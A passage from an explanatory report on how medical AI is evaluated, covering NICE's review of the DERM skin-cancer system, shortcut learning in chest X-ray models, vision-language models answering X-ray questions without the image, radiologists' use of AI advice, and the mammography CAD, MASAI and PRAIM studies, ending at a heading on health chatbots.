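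NICE's committee at first recommended more research before the NHS used DERM. A review panel then ruled that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments. NICE now allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, and requires a health professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin. Until March 2026, NICE classed a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists working from photographs as "essential", according to its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*. It still wants the comparison but could now approve routine use without it.

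Meanwhile, the NHS is expanding its use of the system. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reports that DERM is going live in all 18 trusts in a region of 9 million people and is already used by 25 trusts elsewhere in England. The company says DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". If the second figure means that 99.5% of the lesions DERM clears are harmless, it is less impressive than it sounds, because a service that cleared every urgent referral would be right about 94% of the time.

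Research on these systems still tends to start from lesions that doctors have selected. A trial of a related product, DERM+, reported high accuracy but recruited only patients with a lesion already chosen for biopsy (HealthDay, 2026). Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled studies that had tested AI on new patients and found it comparable to dermatologists at diagnosing melanoma. They also found that many of the studies were at risk of bias, and they called for tests on unselected patients.

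In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced European certification for DERM Zero, a version of DERM that works on a standard smartphone. DERM's published NHS results come from photographs that trained staff took through a dermoscopic lens, so they cannot show how accurate DERM Zero is without that lens.

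## Chest X-ray models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

A skin classifier can lose accuracy when the camera changes because the new pictures look unfamiliar. Chest X-ray models have also failed because they learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Each hospital's X-rays have distinctive features that have nothing to do with the lungs. If one hospital has much more disease than another, a model can raise its score by identifying where an X-ray came from. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the answer in one dataset but isn't a sign of the disease.

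Ordinary training doesn't prevent a model from learning the hospital instead of the disease, because the model will use any pattern that brings its outputs closer to the labels. For example, radiographers put a small metal marker in the picture to show the patient's left or right side, and the markers differ between hospitals. A model can learn to recognise a marker more easily than a faint patch of pneumonia.

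### Guessing pneumonia from the hospital

In a hypothetical example, developers pool 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. Their model cannot extract any information from the lungs, but it can identify which hospital each X-ray came from, so it assigns every patient the average risk for that hospital.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 400 | 100 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 600 | 900 |
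| Risk the model gives everyone | 40% | 10% |

The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Hospital A has 80% of the sick patients and 40% of the healthy ones. The sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, and the model ranks these correctly. It gets the reverse pairs wrong (0.2 × 0.4 = 8%). In the other 44%, both patients come from the same hospital and tie. The AUC is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, and the risk estimates are well calibrated. Within either hospital, the AUC is 0.5, so the model can't help doctors there tell sick patients from healthy ones.

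*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found this effect in real data. The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on images it had not seen.

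| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, far above its AUC at either hospital alone. Ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's also raised its pooled score. When the researchers ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, the AUC was 0.861.

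A separate network trained to identify the source of an X-ray was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It relied heavily on the metal markers, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem, because the network could also identify the hospital from other parts of the image. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

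To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the inflated scores, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
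| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. As the rates diverged, the pooled score rose, with no gain in Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut because the researchers deliberately changed the rates instead of only comparing existing hospitals.

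The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. They also don't show that pooling made the original model worse, since the model trained on data from both hospitals had the highest Indiana score of the three, at 0.815. Although its developers would have been wrong to expect 0.931 there, adding the second hospital may still have been the right decision.

The difference in disease rates was partly an artefact. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department. The labelling software also counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A model can exploit differences in labelling as well as differences in disease.

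### COVID-19 models trained on two separate collections

The problem became more extreme with COVID-19. In early 2020, researchers had few X-rays of patients with the disease, so many took their positive cases from one collection and their negative cases from an older one. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They took 408 positive images from a public collection assembled from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The model did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

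The researchers then examined which parts of the images affected the model's output. The lungs did, but so did the side markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. In one example, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

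They tested other explanations for the drop in accuracy. Simpler models lost as much accuracy, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labeled as infected may have had normal-looking lungs. But accuracy still dropped when they counted only cases in which a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the literature on COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search found 2,212 papers, of which 61 passed their relevance and quality checks. They judged none of the models in those 61 papers to be of potential clinical use. This finding doesn't extend to the other papers, most of which were duplicates, irrelevant or too poorly documented for a detailed review.

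Of the 61 studies, 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. One of the 13 that claimed external validation had tested its model on images from the training set. Several studies used children as the comparison group for adults with COVID-19, so a model could have scored well by telling children from adults.

These models probably did little direct harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science department, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent" because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

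Later studies have used better data, and some report less spectacular results. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, started with a COVID-19 model that had an AUC of 0.76. Its AUC fell to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ended 11 months later. The Toronto kidney model also lost accuracy within its own institution.

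### When the remedies work

Training on images from more hospitals makes a model less dependent on the quirks of any one hospital, but it removes the shortcut only if the source hospital is of little use in predicting the diagnosis. The positive COVID-19 images in DeGrave's first dataset came from many countries, but the negative ones all came from a single American hospital, so the variety did not help. Some developers still treat variety as proof of reliability. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images*, published in 2025, reports a sensitivity above 98% on scans from 19 countries. That figure comes from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the same collection for testing, so it cannot rule out a shortcut present throughout the collection.

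Balancing the disease rates worked in the pneumonia experiment, though it lowered the score. But developers can balance only what they have thought of and recorded. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. Zech and colleagues learned only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Balancing is also impossible when one source has only sick patients and the other has only healthy ones.

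A model can still learn a shortcut when its positive and negative images come from similar sources. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second model on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, expecting this to reduce the problem. It also did well on data like its training images and badly on data from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and an earlier period, while the positive ones came from several hospitals.

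External validation catches shortcuts that exist only in the original hospitals, such as the style of a marker, but misses those that the new hospital shares. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Like the antibiotic orders in Epic's sepsis model, the drain reflects what doctors already know. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that performance fell in two large public collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a test at a new hospital might not reveal the problem. But in an emergency department, patients with a newly collapsed lung do not have a drain yet, and they are the ones it is most important to find.

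DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is related to infection at both the training hospitals and the new ones, some of the accuracy that COVID-19 models keep in external validation still comes from shortcuts.

A more direct test is to change the suspected clue and leave everything else alone. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits an X-ray to add a chosen disease. The paper found that many public chest X-ray models used signs of one disease as a shortcut to another, and that training on edited images removed this shortcut. The method is promising, but researchers still have to guess which clue to edit. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (August 2026) still described shortcuts like these as an obstacle to performing well across hospitals.

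### X-ray questions answered without the X-ray

Newer systems combine a language model with image analysis so they can answer written questions about an X-ray. This adds another possible shortcut, because the wording of a question may reveal the answer. Researchers can check for this by testing the system without the image.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on questions from two medical journals, with and without the accompanying X-rays, skin photographs and other images. GPT-5 scored 80.9% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from JAMA, its score fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%.

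These results reflect the questions more than GPT-5's ability to read images. Many of the questions describe the patient's symptoms, and a good doctor could also make a reasonable guess from those. So the researchers selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the picture. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, which should make a question easier, its score without images fell to 20%. It had apparently been relying on familiar combinations of questions and answers. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer, which a clinic would prefer but which counts as failure on the benchmark.

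In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat the leading image-reading systems and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model had no access to the X-rays, a top score on this benchmark does not show that a system can read them.

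Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading commercial models questions from six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Part of this is luck, because a model that scores 80% on four-option questions would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing blindly. More worrying for clinics, models often described the missing images in detail. When the researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, its answers leaned towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. If an X-ray failed to upload, a doctor might still receive a convincing report on it.

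Removing an image is an unnatural test, because a model may behave differently when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues instead swapped the X-ray for another patient's and kept the question the same. They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them asking whether a particular finding was present. A perfect system would change its response when, and only when, the new X-ray changed the correct answer.

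| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers that changed when the new X-ray had the opposite answer | Correct answers that changed when the new X-ray had the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
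| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

LLaVA-Med, a system built for medical images, answered yes to every question. Mistral's model changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. The top three models did use the image, but when their correct answers became wrong, they still kept about half of them. The text-only model outscored two systems that were given the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on one group of questions in which every finding was present, so answering yes each time would have scored 100%.

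The study tested only systems that anyone can download, so it cannot show how the strongest commercial models would perform. It gives some reassurance, because Gemma declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present when it received no image, and often replied that there was no chest when it received a photograph of a cat. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

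### Radiologists who gained nothing from a good model

A model that reads X-rays well still has to improve a doctor's judgement. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI does this, using 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each of several findings.

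Every radiologist saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read all 60 of their patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier predictions. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. For the reference standard, the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists.

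The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average did not bring them closer to the experts'. The radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the predictions. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average hides gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did worse when it was uncertain. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly, using this model:

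log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The "AI evidence" is the factor by which the prediction should multiply the odds, given what the radiologist already knows. Someone who reasons correctly has b = d = 1. The radiologists had a d close to 1 and a smaller b, so they gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. Underweighting the AI could not by itself have made anyone worse, since even a small adjustment in the right direction helps. But the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

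Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would triple the odds. If the prediction rests on something the radiologist missed, the odds should rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. If it rests only on the same shadow, they should stay at 2 to 1. A radiologist who assumes the evidence is new but gives it half weight (b = 0.5) ends up at about 3.5 to 1, or 78%, which is too low if the AI detected something new and too high if it detected only the shadow.

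The experiment used old cases, an academic model and radiologists who were new to it, although they studied 50 example predictions beforehand. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. The reference standard was also expert opinion, so the result measures agreement with specialists, not patients' health. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists further and found that the effect of AI varied widely between individuals. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would benefit, and inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse.

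Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, unless training can correct these mistakes. According to the RSNA (2025), a society of radiologists, team member Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician-scientist Eric Topol also argued for separate roles in a 2025 editorial. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers some support for this. On average, radiologists did no better than algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but they beat every algorithm on an identifiable 30% of the cases.

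Other results suggest that how a hospital presents the AI, or how long radiologists have used it, may matter. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) randomly assigned radiologists to see either a bare probability or a prediction with an explanation while they looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations did better. Both groups had AI help, so the comparison doesn't show whether either did better than radiologists working alone.

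*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in their normal work to look for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off, so the neglect seen in the experiment may fade with practice. The study does not show whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had become too ready to accept its answers.

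## Mammography, where one generation of software failed and the next succeeded

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were new to the AI. In mammography, which is X-ray imaging of the breast, radiologists have worked with detection software since 1998. The first generation spread through American clinics but did not make radiologists more accurate. In a randomised trial in Sweden, radiologists using a newer system found more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings.

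### How radiologists read screening mammograms

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms, and a radiographer usually takes two images of each breast. In most European programmes two radiologists read every examination, while American clinics usually rely on one. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

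If the readers suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. In European programmes, radiologists often settle doubtful cases at a consensus meeting first. Programmes recall about 2% of women in south-west Sweden, 4% in Germany and 9% in the United States.

The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers a programme finds per 1,000 women screened. It leaves out cancers the programme missed and includes harmless cancers along with dangerous ones. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. Some of these were visible on the earlier images, while others appeared later. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms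 from 119 Swiss cases and saw signs of cancer in only 31% of them.

Interval cancers tend to be aggressive. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, told Live Science (*"A second set of eyes"*) that their rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". It is still a proxy outcome, but it reflects women's health better than the detection rate does.

### The first detection software

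Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved the first product in 1998 based on studies that used test sets of selected mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the early studies supporting CAD measured how well the programs marked known cancers.

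An Italian study from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, shows how such a test can make the software look better than it would in practice. Nineteen radiologists read 120 examinations, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. With the software's marks, they caught the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. In a programme with two such cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes would produce about 350 extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

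American radiologists rarely used computer-aided detection (CAD) until insurers paid for it. In 2001 they used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

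Two large studies then examined the use of CAD in ordinary clinics. The first, published in 2007, followed 43 facilities in three states, including seven that introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. The second, by Lehman and colleagues, covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

| | 2007 study, before CAD | 2007 study, after CAD | 2015 study, without CAD | 2015 study, with CAD |
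|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |

At the seven facilities in the 2007 study, recalls rose by almost a third after they adopted CAD, while the detection rate barely changed. Sensitivity also rose, but this could easily have been chance, because only 156 women had cancer in the period after adoption. The researchers estimated that clinics would recall 157 more women and perform 15 more biopsies for each additional cancer found.

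The 2015 study found no improvement on any measure of accuracy, even when the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with the software. Radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, but not more invasive cancer.

### Why the marks did not help

The old software produced far too many false marks. Lehman and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which CAD helps radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologists would have to act on the one correct mark and dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

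Many radiologists seem to have dismissed nearly all of the CAD marks. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study of digital mammograms in which the marks had no effect on radiologists' interpretations. That would explain why their own recall figures were so similar with and without CAD.

Other readers may have relied on the software too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong, and with CAD that includes trusting the absence of a mark. Lehman and colleagues describe another reader study in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had not marked it. A radiologist could make both mistakes, dismissing the marks while treating unmarked areas as safe.

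The 2015 data provide weak evidence of this. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, partly because radiologists may have used CAD for the more difficult mammograms.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that only 172 of 106,106 women opted out. After the radiographer took the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

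In the AI group, a deep-learning system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. Transpara also marked suspicious areas in examinations scoring 8 or more, but the radiologists were supposed to read the images before turning the marks on. Under the protocol, they were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

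This arrangement saved work because most of the cancers were in a small group of examinations. In the trial's first report, which covered 80,000 women, the 7% of the AI group who scored 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in 5,000. A second reader would have had little to find there, unless the first readers and the software were missing the same cancers. The interval cancers would show whether that was happening.

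| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The cancer detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). There were 83 more recalls with AI, made up of 76 more cancers and 7 more false alarms.

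*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval was below the 20% limit, so AI-supported reading met the trial's standard for non-inferiority.

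The confidence interval also includes no difference, so MASAI has not shown that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) still credited AI with the 12% reduction. The AI group had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 against 48), but the researchers reported that comparison only descriptively.

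Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI to 80.5% with it, a statistically significant difference. The increase means less than it seems to, because screening researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which gives 338/420 and 262/355. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and finding them had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen, to 338/431, or 78%.

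### Why the German study supports less

PRAIM was a larger study in a more varied setting, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the software used, Vara MG, which tagged 57% of examinations as normal. It also acted as a safety net, alerting radiologists when they had judged an examination unsuspicious but the software had rated it highly suspicious.

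Two radiologists read every examination, and each chose whether to use the AI. The researchers put an examination in the AI group if at least one radiologist used the AI. But the radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the work list before they chose. Some read the normal-tagged examinations with the AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. This left a higher proportion of suspicious examinations in the group without AI.

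The researchers learned of this habit during data collection and had to change their analysis. For each examination, they estimated the probability that radiologists would read it with AI, given who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the examination as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
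|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gap in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The adjusted results may well be right, since several other methods gave similar answers and a check with a sham intervention found almost no effect, as it should have. But weighting, unlike MASAI's random assignment, can balance only the factors that researchers include. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

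The safety net provides more direct evidence. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its alerts, 204 of which led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal.

### What changed the second time

Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The data included more than 10,000 cancers, some of them marked on earlier mammograms where they were visible but radiologists had missed them. The old software put up to four marks on an average mammogram, while Transpara left most examinations unmarked. The switch from film to digital images can't explain the improvement, because Lehman and colleagues had studied the old software on digital mammograms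 too.

The division of labour also changed. The old software gave radiologists an extra task on every mammogram. In MASAI, the software removed the second reading from more than 90% of examinations and flagged those that needed the most attention. This change in workflow may matter as much as the model. Hernström and colleagues cite studies in Sweden and Hungary in which AI plus one reader found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two readers. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain came from different software or from showing radiologists the scores and marks as they read.

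The comparison was also stronger than in the American studies, which compared mammograms read with and without CAD but let facilities or radiologists choose whether to use it. The old software had been tested in a randomised trial before. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. But American clinics had mostly used CAD with a single reader, so there was no second reading for the software to replace.

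Finally, MASAI counted the cancers that radiologists found with the new software's help, whereas early studies of the old software counted the cancers the software marked. The MASAI researchers then waited two years to count the cancers the radiologists had missed. Because all these changes came at once, the trial cannot show which of them led to the better results.

### Whether the extra cancers needed finding

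Overdiagnosis means detecting a cancer that would never have harmed the patient, who is then treated unnecessarily. The old software raised this concern because it increased detection of DCIS, some of which never becomes invasive. In MASAI, by contrast, 53 of the 76 extra cancers found with AI were invasive. The AI group also had 21 more cases of DCIS, of which 12 were high-grade, 9 intermediate and none low-grade. An expert panel wrote in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that this pattern suggested "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis".

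The panel's reading is plausible but too confident. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Radiologists also found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. That leaves about 65 more cancers in the AI group, although both groups should have started with about the same number. Chance may explain some of the difference. The rest must have undetected counterparts in the comparison group. The next mammogram will probably reveal many of these, but some might never have caused symptoms.

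However, radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, in the AI group and 6 in the group screened without AI. If AI is finding dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers in later screening rounds.

The German results give more reason to worry. After adjustment, DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, an increase that accounts for more than half of the extra cancers. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

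### Whether radiologists will trust the software too much

MASAI's designers used automation bias on purpose. They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them look more carefully. The radiologists still recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. The trial's results already include any harm that automation bias did during it.

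The trial cannot rule out harm that develops later. The detection gain rose from 20% in the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues think radiologists' growing trust in the AI may have contributed. The same trust could make radiologists less careful when the software is wrong. The number of invasive lobular cancers found, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, is worth watching. Radiologists found 31 in the AI group and 40 in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

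Experience may also have protected the Swedish radiologists. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening mammograms for more than five years. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not apply where readers have less experience.

### Countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram

The saving in work does not carry over to countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Including consensus meetings, MASAI's radiologists did 1.15 readings per woman with AI and 2.07 without. An American clinic that normally does one reading per woman would therefore do slightly more work if it copied the Swedish procedure.

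The effect on detection is harder to predict. A single reader misses more cancers than two do, so AI might help American women more than Swedish women. But American radiologists already recall about four times as many women as Swedish radiologists do, and MASAI did not test how readers with such high recall rates respond to a risk score. A trial in a single-reader country would have to compare one radiologist using AI with one working alone.

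### Results outside Sweden

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, reports that British researchers tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared long after screening. The system flagged 25% of the interval cancers.

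That last figure has the same limitation as the early evidence for CAD, because flagging a cancer on a stored image does not show that a radiologist would have recalled the woman. The researchers also ran a silent trial on 9,266 cases at 12 working sites, where they found a distribution shift and had to recalibrate the operating threshold. A service that relied only on the stored images would have started with the wrong threshold.

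*AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reports on another British trial, which found that an AI system called Mia could increase detection by 10.4% over human readers alone.

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and its results may not fully apply to later versions. In Norway, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

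Some Swedish and Danish screening programmes already use AI, largely because they are short of radiologists, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The article also lists randomised trials under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

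## Chatbots that advise the public

Trained staff take the images that mammography software analyses, and a radiologist decides what to do with its output. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to do both jobs, choosing which symptoms to mention and then deciding whether to stay at home or call an ambulance.

ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. In a survey that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

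### The Oxford trial

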